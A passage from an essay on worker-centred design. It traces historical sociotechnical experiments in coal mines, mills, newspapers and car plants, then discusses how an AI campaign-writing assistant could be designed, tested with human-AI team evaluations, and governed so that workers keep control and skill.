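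Workers would also keep their claim to a say in how automation happens, because the change will disrupt their lives however little they add to output. Someone about to lose her job can still reasonably ask for notice, a share of the gains and time to build a life that doesn't depend on it. Autor and Thompson doubt that she could count on getting these. Voters who work for a living can present themselves as contributors, and Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not last if most citizens seemed to be only claimants. If they are right, workers have the most power to win such terms while employers still need them.

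## Did earlier attempts to design work around workers succeed?

In 1949, the British state had just taken over the coal mines, and productivity was not keeping pace with the new machinery. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%, according to Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, studied the pits with his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Their research began the tradition of sociotechnical design, which treats machines and the organisation of the people around them as one system and tries to design both together. Over the next forty years, researchers, unions and firms tried the idea in mines, mills, newspapers and car plants. Their results help to show whether the same technology can support both better and worse jobs, and whether the better jobs reduce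 output.

### Two ways to work a coalface

In the older method of coal mining, small teams dug by hand from short faces and did every task themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the work along a much longer face and over three shifts. One shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and another moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* summarises Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper on the effects. Nobody could see the whole task any more, morale fell, and the men blamed one another when things went wrong. Managers couldn't watch the whole operation either, so they added layers of supervision.

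Bamforth knew of an alternative in a new seam at his old Yorkshire pit, where miners with modern equipment had gone back to working in groups that swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men had proposed how to staff it. Senior managers at the coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the scheme in the 1951 paper. Trist says they feared losing control if groups became more autonomous.

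The researchers later got a proper comparison in Durham, where some teams ran ordinary longwall equipment in a similar way, known locally as composite working. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared a conventional and a composite face in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. The conventional face had 38 men in 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay deal. The composite face had a single team of 41 men, who split their pay equally and rotated through tasks and shifts on a system they had designed.

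| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time lost to interruptions and extra work | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the coal-shovelling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

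The groups on the conventional face made most of the extra work for one another. Cutters, paid by the yard, left coal for the next shift to dig out. The men who shoveled coal, paid by the ton, took little care in placing the roof supports that others would have to move. Nobody objected, because the mine paid for the extra work. A marketing firm could create the same problem by judging its copy team on the number of AI drafts it produces and leaving its lawyers to find the false claims in them.

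The composite face produced 51% more coal per man, but it also had a thicker layer of coal and a better haulage system. After allowing for both, its advantage was about 22% (95 divided by 78). Trist and colleagues say that comparing one pair of faces can establish the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expect the best conventional faces to beat the worst composite ones. Autonomy may not explain all of the advantage, because the men on the composite face had also chosen their own teammates, and 42% of their possible earnings depended on the whole team's output.

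A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of how a team divides its work. Two composite teams worked side by side in the same pit, with the same machinery and pay agreement. In one, most men kept to a single job, while in the other they rotated. The rotating team produced only 20 to 30 tons more coal a week. When conditions worsened and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but did not change significantly in the rotating team, which could spread the hardest work around. The two designs were almost equally productive, so a manager who looked only at tonnage would barely have noticed that one was much harder on the men. The weak version of worker-centred design assumes this kind of situation.

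### Why better arrangements didn't spread

The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results. Trist reports that it was busy closing uneconomic pits and negotiating a national agreement on mechanisation, and did not want to upset the unions. The miners' national executive never replied when its Durham branch sent it the report. In another coalfield, self-managing groups broke up after the regional union won special pay for the men who operated the new machines. Trist suggests that unconscious envy of innovators played a part, but his own account contains plainer reasons, including that both sides had systems of pay and authority to protect.

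On the composite face, one of the three officials who ran the shifts was no longer needed, and several junior supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished. Most of them adapted by spending more time on safety and supplies. Still, giving workers more control usually means taking some from the people who would have to approve the design.

In 1953 a researcher at a cotton mill in Ahmedabad, India, mentioned the idea of a group of workers taking charge of a group of looms. The weavers came back the next day with a plan, and the results exceeded expectations. Accounts differ on how long the change lasted. Mumford writes in *Socio-technical Design* that the old methods had returned by 1963. Trist says that the sheds with automatic looms kept group working, while the others gradually returned to the old methods as training lapsed and new managers arrived. The leader of the textile union told Trist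 that other mill owners had not copied the scheme because they did not want to share power.

A trial of self-managing sections in an American coal mine in the 1970s failed to spread because of resentment among the miners. The first section did well on productivity and safety, so the mine started a second. Some inexperienced recruits got places in it and received the top rate of pay, while experienced men elsewhere in the mine earned less. The dispute split the union. A firm that gives one team better AI tools and more freedom could cause the same resentment, even if the tools work.

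Mumford, who worked in sociotechnical design herself, attributes its rise and fall mainly to the labour market. By 1973, Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work, and Norway gave workers a legal right to demand jobs with variety and room to learn. Firms were expanding then and struggled to find and keep staff. When jobs became scarce in the 1980s, firms turned to cutting costs and regarded sociotechnical projects as expensive and risky. This fits the economic argument that the market protects good work best for people who can easily leave. It also suggests that many employers adopted the projects to recruit staff and dropped them when recruiting became easy.

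### What newspaper workers designed for themselves

Some Scandinavian researchers concluded that the sociotechnical tradition had not lived up to its ideals, and worked with unions instead of managers. This work began in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories in 1970, according to Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere*. The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1985. Newspapers were starting to lay out pages on computers instead of by hand, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted the new tools to protect and extend its members' skills, as Bauhaus Dessau explains.

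The graphic workers in the project could not say what they wanted from equipment they had never used, and the computer scientists did not know how to lay out a page. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and other members of the project, describes how the group dealt with this by building a laboratory with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and slides of screens that did not yet exist. The workers laid out pages on these mock-ups and found out what was missing or awkward. The group also used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of organising the work around the machines.

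These sessions produced a list of requirements for a text and image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested the image-processing part in real production. The researchers say the pilot software mattered less than the method and what the union learned. About 50,000 union members received a 48-page final newsletter, and those who had followed the project knew at least as well as their employers what to ask of the new technology.

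The workers' jobs changed little, though. Bødker and colleagues write that the union projects of the early 1980s did not change production or raise productivity, and that the work "did not really become more 'rewarding'". Managers opposed the union's proposed changes to work, and the union opposed the managers' proposed technology. UTOPIA had unusually friendly partners, since the state owned the manufacturer and *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic newspaper. If a good specification could not change production there, it would probably have struggled more at an ordinary commercial paper.

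A Stanford University course page also argues that the project was too narrow because it protected only the graphic workers' craft and disregarded newspaper staff who had less power and as much to lose from the new system. The Turing Transformation showed that asking only current staff what they want has the same weakness.

UTOPIA's method spread much further than its software. Testing cheap mock-ups with users became common practice in interface design, although Bødker and colleagues think many developers endorse it without taking it seriously. Bødker and colleagues also noted in 2000 that workplaces had changed in the direction the unions had wanted, with higher productivity and the support of top managers, even though the unions had grown weaker. The researchers leave open how much of this change came from better technology, which by then gave workers more control over their own tools.

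Another union initiative did reach a mass market. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, certified computer screens and other equipment that met its standards, and by 2000 more than 100 million people were using certified products. Most of them didn't know that a union was behind the label. But a standard for a screen is much easier to write than one for a good job, and buyers can adopt it without giving workers any more authority.

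### Uddevalla and NUMMI

Volvo tested worker-centred design on cars that had to compete with those of the world's best manufacturers. At its Uddevalla plant in Sweden, some forty teams built cars in parallel, and each worker's sequence of tasks took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, as Berggren notes in *Point/Counterpoint*. At NUMMI, a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota in California, the sequence took about sixty seconds. In eight hours of work, a NUMMI worker would repeat the sequence 480 times, compared with two to five times for a worker at Uddevalla.

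In *Designed for Learning*, Adler and Cole (1993) argued emphatically that NUMMI was the better plant at improving continuously while keeping up morale. A short, standard sequence does make improvements easier to share. If everyone fits a door in the same way, a worker who finds a quicker way can show all the others, whereas forty teams with their own methods may each have to discover it. Berggren objected that Adler and Cole treated an intensified Taylorism, the practice of breaking work into short, prescribed steps, as the only way to organise learning. Mumford is sceptical about morale under this kind of "lean production", which she says used teams and gave people several skills but made the work faster and more stressful.

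Volvo announced in 1992 that it would close both Uddevalla and Kalmar, an older plant that had also replaced the traditional assembly line with group work. Volvo was selling too few cars to fill its factories, and its managers thought that closing the two smaller ones would cut overheads. Adler and Cole, who preferred NUMMI, say that poor performance was not the reason, though critics of worker-centred design could easily take the closures as proof that it had failed. Kalmar had higher productivity and quality than Volvo's main plant at Torslanda, and Uddevalla already matched Torslanda on productivity.

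But matching Torslanda was a modest achievement, because Volvo also had to compete with other companies' plants. Defenders of Uddevalla put its productivity at about the average for European car plants when Volvo decided to close it. That average was improving quickly, from 36.9 hours of work per car to 25.3 within a few years. Uddevalla showed that workers could build whole sections of a car without lowering the company's productivity, but it closed before anyone could find out whether this way of working could keep up with rivals that improved every year.

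### What surveys of many jobs add

Case studies can mislead because researchers tend to write about remarkable workplaces. In 2007 Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson pooled 259 studies covering 219,625 people. Features of the job itself, such as autonomy, variety and feedback, explained 34% of the variation in job satisfaction and 25% in rated performance. Social features, such as support from colleagues, explained a further 17% and 9%. The social result matters for AI because a tool can leave someone's tasks intact and still remove her reasons to talk to colleagues.

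The satisfaction figures rely heavily on workers' own reports. When the same person describes the job and says how she feels about it, a good mood can raise both answers, and a satisfied worker may notice variety that a bored colleague overlooks. The performance figure also comes from ratings, not measured output. The bank study by Hackman and colleagues, which followed people through an actual change, found no gain even in rated performance.

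Evidence from many jobs therefore supports the claim that better-designed work makes people more satisfied, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting higher output. The case studies are consistent with this, as composite mining raised output while Uddevalla only equalled its sister plant. An employer could reasonably expect a better job to cost little, but would be unwise to count on it paying for itself.

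### Machines that could not learn the job

Managers in Durham were choosing between two ways of organising about forty men. Neither side could propose a coalface with no men at all, because the coal-cutting machine could not shovel coal or prop up a roof. Employers who use AI increasingly have the option of using no workers, as the latest Remote Labor Index results suggest. The mines are evidence that the same machine can support good and bad jobs, but they offer little guidance on what happens when a machine can do the job alone.

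According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, British miners' groups kept their autonomy through changes in pay and several new technologies but lost it to full automation, which included surveillance systems that let managers see how the men worked. The miners had been able to manage themselves partly because nobody above ground could watch them. An AI system can record every prompt, draft and correction from its first day, so an office team may lose this protection long before the software can replace anyone.

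XSEL, a 1980s program from Digital Equipment Corporation, is a closer precedent for AI. It was an expert system, an early form of AI that applied rules taken from human experts, and it helped sales staff work out which parts a customer's computer needed. According to Mumford, its future users rethought their own jobs before the software arrived, and the company put it into use successfully. She took part in this work, so her verdict is not independent. XSEL also only handled computer configuration, and the sales staff still had to win the customer.

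Herrmann applies the sociotechnical principles to current AI and warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. He says a firm can either use only highly reliable systems or use less reliable ones and depend on people's knowledge to make up for their weaknesses. The second option gives people an indispensable role in which they can keep developing their skills, but that role depends on faults that developers are working to remove.

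UTOPIA's method also carries a risk that it did not have in 1981. When the graphic workers laid out pages on cardboard equipment, they showed how they made decisions, and the researchers used this to specify a better tool. If the marketing specialist worked through a campaign in front of a developer today, a recording of the session could help the developer design software she would enjoy using, but it could also be used to train a system that writes the campaign without her. She would have good reason to ask which use the developer intended before agreeing to take part.

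## How would a worker-centred AI system be built and tested?

Suppose the developer promises in writing to use recordings of the marketing specialist's work only in a tool for her. She and her colleagues then agree to help build a campaign-writing assistant. Researchers have tested some of the design choices this involves, but much of the published advice is still untested.

### Choosing what to hand over

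The team first splits a campaign into stages, such as researching the market, talking to the client, choosing the angle and tone, writing the copy, checking legal claims and adapting the result to a dozen formats. For each stage, every specialist says how much of it she would want AI to do if AI could do all of it. She also rates the stage on the five statements about pointless work that Ghia and colleagues found predict which work people want to hand over. The team has to ask its own members because people who do the same task disagree so much that a national average is a poor guide to any one office.

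Ghia and colleagues recommend using such ratings as a check alongside technical feasibility and the firm's own requirements. For instance, the specialists may find the legal check pointless, but the firm still needs it done.

A dull task can also be worth keeping. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe earlier research on an organisation that automated its simplest customer-service requests. Staff found the remaining emotional support work more meaningful but also more demanding, because the easy requests had given them a break. An hour of resizing pictures after a difficult client call may give the specialist a similar break. She might not notice this until the task is gone, so the developer should automate a stage for a two-week trial and ask her again before removing the old method.

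The stages that people keep should also form a complete job. According to Herrmann, a well-designed task includes preparation, planning, execution and control. Approving finished drafts involves only control. If the specialist still chooses the angle, does part of the writing and makes the final decision, her work includes some of all four, even if the AI produces most of the words.

### Dividing the work at each stage

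The table shows a division the team might settle on. The levels come from the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (AI working alone) to H5 (continuous human involvement).

| Stage | Division of work | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | AI collects past results, and she decides what matters | H3 |
| Client calls | She talks, and AI takes notes | H5 |
| Angle and tone | She decides, and AI comments if she asks | H4 |
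| Copy | She writes a brief, AI offers options, and she edits | H3 |
| Legal check | AI flags doubtful claims, and she or a lawyer rules on them | H3 |
| Dozen formats | AI makes them, and she looks over a few | H2 |

The copy is the hardest stage to divide. For *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (2024), Chen and Chan had experts and non-experts write advertisements alone, with a language model as a ghostwriter that drafted the copy, or with one as a sounding board that commented on copy they had written themselves. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), the researchers judged the advertisements by the clicks they got on social media. With a sounding board, non-experts came close to matching the experts. Ghostwriting led people to revise less, and it made the experts' work worse because they stuck too closely to the machine's draft.

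This is encouraging for the specialist, because the sounding board left people more of the writing and also served the employer better. But models have improved much since then, and sticking to a model's draft harms an expert's work only when the draft is worse than what she would have written. If a firm repeated the test today, the ghostwriter might well get more clicks. The case for the sounding board would then depend on its benefits to the writer.

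Non-experts and experts needed different help, which suggests that the assistant should adjust to its user. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn't just happen. Companies need to act* reports that Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Zana Buçinca recommend systems that learn how much help to give based on the user's skill, the difficulty of the task and the AI's confidence. But if its makers reward the system for the quality of the current campaign, it will give the most help to juniors, who have the most to learn from struggling. In the Trio experiment, the developers who had AI fix their errors learned least. Acemoglu and Buçinca also want AI to support skill development, so the reward would have to include how well juniors write without help.

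### Designing the screen

Ranjit and colleagues offer the most detailed advice on how people should interact with such a system, in four groups of proposals. One of their examples is a marketing specialist who gets full campaign drafts from AI and ends up editing them instead of starting from her own ideas. They based the advice on their surveys and did not test it. They list its effects on autonomy, enjoyment and skill as open research questions, so any evidence for it has to come from other researchers' experiments.

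| Proposal | In the campaign assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The worker writes her intentions first | She types two or three key ideas before the AI drafts anything | Related experiments |
| The AI offers several alternatives | It shows a handful of headlines or outlines, never one finished text | Open question |
| She accepts text piece by piece | She takes or rejects single sentences, with no "Replace all" button | One close experiment |
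| She marks stages to keep | Ticking "I want to do this part myself" limits the AI to comments | Open question |
| AI stays in the background when people talk | It prepares a summary before a client call and takes notes in silence | Studies of medical scribes |
| Answers are plain by default | Replies are short, and a slider changes their length and tone | Surveys of preferences |

The idea of writing intentions first has some support. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) asked 29 people to prompt an AI for short stories. The ordinary version of the software let people send a prompt of any length. A second version made anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words hold down the send button for up to a minute, with shorter waits for longer prompts. A third made them move a slider up and down, as many as 225 times for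 the shortest prompts. Both obstacles led people to write longer prompts and feel more psychological ownership, the feeling that the stories were their own, but also made the task more demanding and frustrating. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

In a follow-up with 30 people, the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts got even longer, but ownership didn't rise any further, plausibly because the extra words came from the AI's ideas. If so, the campaign assistant should ask the specialist for her key ideas rather than suggest its own.

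Obstacles like these can also keep people thinking. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to wait before seeing an AI's suggestion thought about it more analytically and relied on it less blindly. In a gentler version from MIT Sloan, the user forms an initial view before seeing the AI's suggestion. The assistant could hide its headlines until the specialist had written one.

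In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people an editor that suggested text only when asked. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long and appeared in grey, and the writer could accept it with a key or ignore it. Even with this cautious design, people felt less ownership of what they wrote with the tool, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. Their workload fell by about 0.9 points, and the quality of the writing stayed much the same.

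The drop in ownership is less certain because people always wrote an email alone, but a proposal and a cover letter with AI, and they may feel more ownership of an email anyway. However, earlier experiments that Joshi and Vogel review also found that AI suggestions reduced ownership, and that whole paragraphs reduced it more than sentences did. Shorter suggestions therefore seem to limit the loss without preventing it. The experiments also found that people who worked the AI's text into their own by hand felt more ownership than people whose software inserted it.

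Letting people mark the stages they want to keep mainly helps to handle disagreement, because one specialist can choose the copy and a colleague the research. It also suits people who dislike being led. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a system that guides a writer through the whole process and keeps asking for input. Its test users were a limited group of students and graduates, and *CoWriter* acknowledges that expert and creative writers may prefer less guidance. A compulsory brief that is useful to a junior might be tiresome for a specialist with ten years' experience.

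The scribe studies support the proposal for client calls, at least indirectly. The clinicians in Singapore made eye contact with patients for more of each consultation when software took the notes. Ranjit and colleagues would also let AI answer routine scheduling messages but send delicate ones to a person, with a short draft to edit. They would judge the design by whether people spent more time with one another without a heavier workload, and whether they complained that their conversations felt scripted.

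The plain default has the weakest support because it rests on what people say they like, and the evidence on that is mixed. Workers in the survey preferred straightforward systems to polite ones, but Ghia and colleagues, using the same survey, found that people still valued politeness and empathy from AI in tasks they thought pointless. Developers can settle this at low cost by giving two groups different defaults and timing how long each takes to correct the AI's mistakes, as Ranjit and colleagues suggest.

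### Credit and hours

People can lose recognition even when an assistant leaves them in charge of every sentence. In early 2024, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people working in IT, restaurants and bars, and healthcare. They asked people to imagine how AI would change both decent work, meaning basic conditions such as hours, pay and security, and meaningful work. Healthcare workers expected better hours but less credit. One doctor said that physicians earn respect by remembering details their colleagues have missed, and that this would end once software reminded everyone. Restaurant and bar workers expected more respect for working alongside advanced technology, but longer hours because someone would have to supervise and correct it.

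These are predictions, mostly from people who had hardly used AI at work, so they are better evidence of people's hopes and fears than of AI's effects. Ghosh and colleagues draw five guidelines from them, which they have not tested: protect workers' standing, acknowledge the effort of checking AI's output, support contact between people, let workers adjust how much the AI does, and help them develop.

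For the campaign assistant, the guideline about effort would mean counting time spent checking as work. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest reports that show who contributed what. But a report based on word counts might credit the AI with 80% of a campaign whose success depended on an angle the specialist described in ten words. A record of decisions, such as who chose the angle and which options she turned down, would describe her part more fairly.

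### When the assistant starts to decide

If the developer later lets the assistant launch campaigns and drop those that perform badly by itself, workers may need different explanations from it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems that differed in who made the decision. They found that the same request, such as "explain yourself", meant different things depending on who decided.

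Doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. They wanted explanations that helped them check its advice, including warnings when a poor scan or unfamiliar data made that advice less reliable. Experienced doctors wanted a brief signal and trainees needed the reasoning, but the systems gave everyone the same output.

Bank staff had to tell customers whether the AI had approved or refused their loans. One loan officer saw two friends in very similar situations get different answers and could only tell them he was sorry. The staff wanted to know what a customer could change to get a loan. They also wanted a way to record circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

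In the remaining cases, the AI acted as a manager by assigning work or setting the expected choice. Staff at a restaurant or café chain wanted to know why the same colleague always got the same station, but explanations of individual shifts could not answer that. They also missed talking to their human managers. A recruiting director could in theory overrule the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

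Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, which means workers have to answer for decisions the AI has made. If the assistant drops a campaign, the client will phone the specialist, who will need reasons the client can understand and a button to restart the campaign. She needed neither when the assistant only suggested headlines. The recruiting director's case suggests that an assistant can also go from suggesting to deciding without a software update. Its ranking becomes an instruction, for example, if the specialist's boss starts asking why she didn't use the top-ranked headline.

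The interviews can't show that authority alone causes these differences. All the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in finance, so doctors and bankers may just want different things. Still, the advice from Lee and colleagues is easy to follow. They recommend that before a system goes into use, the firm ask where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what those people will need. The developer should ask again each time the assistant gains a new power.

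### Testing the person and the AI together

Developers usually test a model by itself, which says little about how the specialist will do with it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The tester has to specify who the person is, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes the team's performance as

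Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's.

Here are invented scores out of 100 for two campaign assistants, each tested with the same specialist for two hours.

| | Specialist alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 75 | 76 |

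An ordinary benchmark would rank B higher, but a firm that plans to keep its specialists should buy A. Such reversals may occur in practice. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which the model that was most accurate on its own could make a human-AI team less effective, because people found a more complex model harder to predict.

Team scores can mislead too. The specialist's gain from assistant A, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson call uplift, is 78 − 60 = 18 points. If a year of using it lowered her unaided score to 50 while the team still scored 78, her uplift would rise to 28, and the tool would look more valuable because it had made her worse at working alone. Testers can avoid this by always comparing her results with her score from before she had the tool.

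A team score doesn't protect anyone's job either. The lab also recommends reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds to the score. If the specialist's second hour with the assistant added only one point, a firm would have a good reason to cut that hour. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* would therefore also measure what the person gets out of the work, including learning, mental effort and a sense of control.

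Existing benchmarks test only part of what a worker-centred system needs. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a set of programming problems designed so that current AI models fail alone and people without AI take impractically long. It is useful for comparing AI partners, but it can't show how often real work needs both a person and AI, because its designers included only problems that do. As models improve, they will also solve more of these problems alone. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real labour-market tasks, cites evidence that letting people give a system feedback can reduce their trust in it even when its accuracy improves, so trust is a poor measure of quality.

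The main obstacle is cost. Critics of Haupt and Brynjolfsson could fairly object that nobody can recruit specialists for every new version of a model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* addresses this with three levels of testing. Developers would test the AI alone for basic ability, use simulated people to try out ways of working together, and save real participants for systems close to release. Tests of a single feature are affordable even with real people. For example, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, randomly assigned 486 participants to versions of a creative task led by either the person or the model.

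Simulated people are least useful for testing how an assistant affects its users, which matters most here. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* accepts that they probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users. A simulated specialist won't get bored or lose writing skills. Short tests with real people can also mislead, because people tend to overestimate an AI teammate at first and trust it less over time. Only a trial lasting months in a real office could show whether the assistant is good for the people using it.

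### Choosing between designs

Such a trial produces several numbers, and the firm needs a rule for combining them. The invented figures below describe a team of five at another firm that tries four designs. Felt control is the average answer to a survey. Unaided skill is the average score on a campaign that each person writes without AI at the end of the trial.

| Design | Campaigns a week | Felt control (out of 5) | Unaided skill (out of 100) |
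|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 4.3 | 75 |
| AI drafts | 12 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Worker briefs, AI offers options | 10 | 3.9 | 73 |
| AI only checks | 8 | 4.4 | 76 |

A firm that looks only at output will choose AI drafts. No firm using a sensible rule would choose no AI, since a checking tool does better on all three measures.

One way to include the workers' side is a weighted sum:

total = campaigns + w × (control + skill / 10)

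Here w is the number of weekly campaigns the firm would give up for one more point of control, or ten more points of skill.

| Design | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 18.8 | 42.4 |
| AI drafts | **16.2** | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| Worker briefs, AI offers options | 15.6 | **21.2** | 43.6 |
| AI only checks | 14.0 | 20.0 | **44.0** |

The choice depends on the weight w. The AI-drafts design scores highest if w is below about 0.7, the checking tool if w is above 2.5, and the design with briefs in between. Nobody can look up the right value, and a manager who wants a particular design can choose a weight that favours it.

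The alternative is a floor, a minimum that a design must meet whatever its output:

maximise campaigns, subject to control ≥ 3.5 and skill ≥ 70

The AI drafts design fails both conditions. Of the three designs left, the one with briefs produces the most campaigns. It gives the firm three of the five extra campaigns that AI drafts would have brought.

The two rules select different designs as AI improves. Suppose a better model raises output under the AI drafts design from 12 campaigns to 13 and does nothing for the other designs. With w at 1, the design's weighted sum becomes 21.4, now the highest, although workers' control and skill are as low as before. With a weighted sum, enough output can make up for any loss to the worker. Floors prevent that, so they are the better choice for anyone who thinks people have a claim to some control over their work.

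They do so by giving up some output, which would be hard to defend for something like a cancer drug. Floors also reject near misses, such as a design with 11 campaigns and a control score of 3.4. And they don't count any gain above the minimum. A design with 10.2 campaigns that only just met both floors would beat the one with briefs, though its users would be worse off on both measures. A firm can fix this last fault by using floors to rule designs out and a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

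Floors also need more data than a single team can supply. If individual ratings of control vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five people has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9, so a team that scores 3.9 could easily have a true average of 3.2. With 25 people the margin shrinks to 0.4, which is just enough to show that 3.9 is above a floor of 3.5. Skill needs a larger sample. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15, it takes about 96 people to be equally sure that an average of 73 is above 70. Comparing each person with her own earlier result would need fewer people, because it removes the differences between good and weak writers. It would also show who is losing out, which an average can hide, since a team averages 3.9 if half its members are at 4.9 and half at 2.9.

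### What goes wrong after release

Once software must score above a floor before a firm can use it, people have reasons to raise the score without improving the work. A manager may hint at the answers he wants. A developer can more subtly make the tool feel better than it is. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, half the writers got suggestions adapted to a sample of their own earlier writing. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the other half, but the share of AI text in their drafts was also five percentage points higher. If the assistant copied the specialist's style, her felt control could pass the floor while she wrote less each month.

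Workers' survey answers can be checked against records of what they do. Ranjit and colleagues propose logging whether the AI suggested, drafted or carried out each step and who made the final decision. If the specialist reports plenty of control but accepts nearly every suggestion within seconds, there is a problem with the survey or the job. Ghia and colleagues add that frequent overrides at a stage meant to need little human input are a sign that the AI is failing there. Because these logs can also be used for surveillance, the firm should see only team totals.

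People also get used to worse work. Suppose the firm had chosen AI drafts, and after two years the average rating for control had risen from 2.4 to 3.6. The software would now meet that floor even though it hadn't changed. New staff who have never written a campaign might rate it higher still. The skill test would still reveal the problem, since getting used to worse work doesn't raise a score of 60. The firm could also let people switch designs for a fortnight every year, so they rate each one with the other fresh in mind.

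Protecting people's part in the work often slows them down, and many will avoid the extra work if they can. Joshi and Vogel dropped six of their first 35 participants, who had technical problems or seemed to have pasted in their prompts. They also describe a study in which people would accept lower pay for help from an AI writer. If the assistant insists on a brief, a specialist with a deadline may open a general chatbot in another window and ask for the whole campaign, which would leave her without the protection and cost the developer a customer. It probably helps to ask for two or three ideas, as Ranjit and colleagues suggest, rather than 150 words, and to ask only at the stages she has marked as her own.

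The most serious failure can happen without any change to the software. The team of five works 200 hours a week, so a quota of ten campaigns allows 20 hours for each. If a manager sees the time saved and raises the quota to twelve, each campaign gets under 17 hours. People will then rush their briefs and take the first option the AI offers, and the design with briefs will in practice become one where the AI writes the drafts.

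Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes workers who outlined objects in video by hand, sometimes adjusting the same outline over hundreds of frames. Their company brought in software that could predict the outline in later frames. A tool like this could make the day easier or bring the same strain over many more videos, depending on how many the company then expects. In the marketing team, floors on control and skill would reveal the damage from a higher quota only after months of surveys and tests. A minimum of 20 hours for each campaign would prevent it directly. The developer can recommend that minimum and build it into the assistant's scheduling, but the employer sets the quota.

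## Who should decide which tasks are automated?

Two firms can buy the same software and leave their staff with very different jobs. Partnership on AI interviewed customer service agents in India whose software listened to their calls, suggested solutions in pop-ups and warned them when a conversation sounded heated. Some employers told agents to treat the pop-ups as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them in all but extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups had seen the software make mistakes, but those who could overrule it felt more control over the quality of their service. Some employers used the software's assessments of calls only for coaching, while others used them in performance reviews. These differences came from employers' policies, so improving the software would not have removed them.

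Partnership on AI traces such differences to decisions that companies make long before they choose software. A company that wants its staff to stay and build up experience has a use for tools that advise them. A company that barely trains people and expects to replace them every few months will prefer software that monitors them and leaves little to their judgment. Vendors build for both kinds of buyer, and technical teams set the defaults, usually before anyone asks the workers. *From Tool to Agent* points out that the person using a system may neither have chosen how much it does by itself nor benefit from it.

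Employers have good reasons to make most of these decisions. They pay for the tools and answer to customers, and few people would want staff to vote on every minor software change. Workers have a stronger claim to a say when a tool changes what they do all day, because the change burdens them in ways the employer may not notice.

### Who has the last word

The main ways of giving workers a say differ most in what happens when they and their employer disagree.

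| Arrangement | If workers and employer disagree | Can it keep a task in human hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual settings | Each worker chooses, within limits the employer sets | Yes, for that worker |
| Consultation | The employer decides | Only by persuasion |
| Works council (elected by staff, Germany) | A conciliation board decides, if the tool can monitor staff | Mostly indirectly |
| Screenwriters' agreement (United States) | An arbitrator decides whether the employer broke it | Partly, through pay and credit |
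| EU AI Act | The employer decides, after informing workers | No |
| International convention on platform work | National law settles it | No |

Individual settings are the easiest to provide. If the campaign assistant lets a marketing specialist reserve the copywriting for herself, she doesn't have to persuade anybody. But her choice can cost her money when colleagues choose differently. Suppose two specialists share a monthly bonus of $1,000 in proportion to the campaigns they finish. Each finishes eight campaigns a month if she writes the copy and ten if AI drafts it, and writing is worth $40 a month to each of them. The table shows what one of them gets, including the $40 if she writes the copy.

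| | Colleague writes | Colleague uses AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| She writes | $540 | $484 |
| She uses AI drafts | $556 | $500 |

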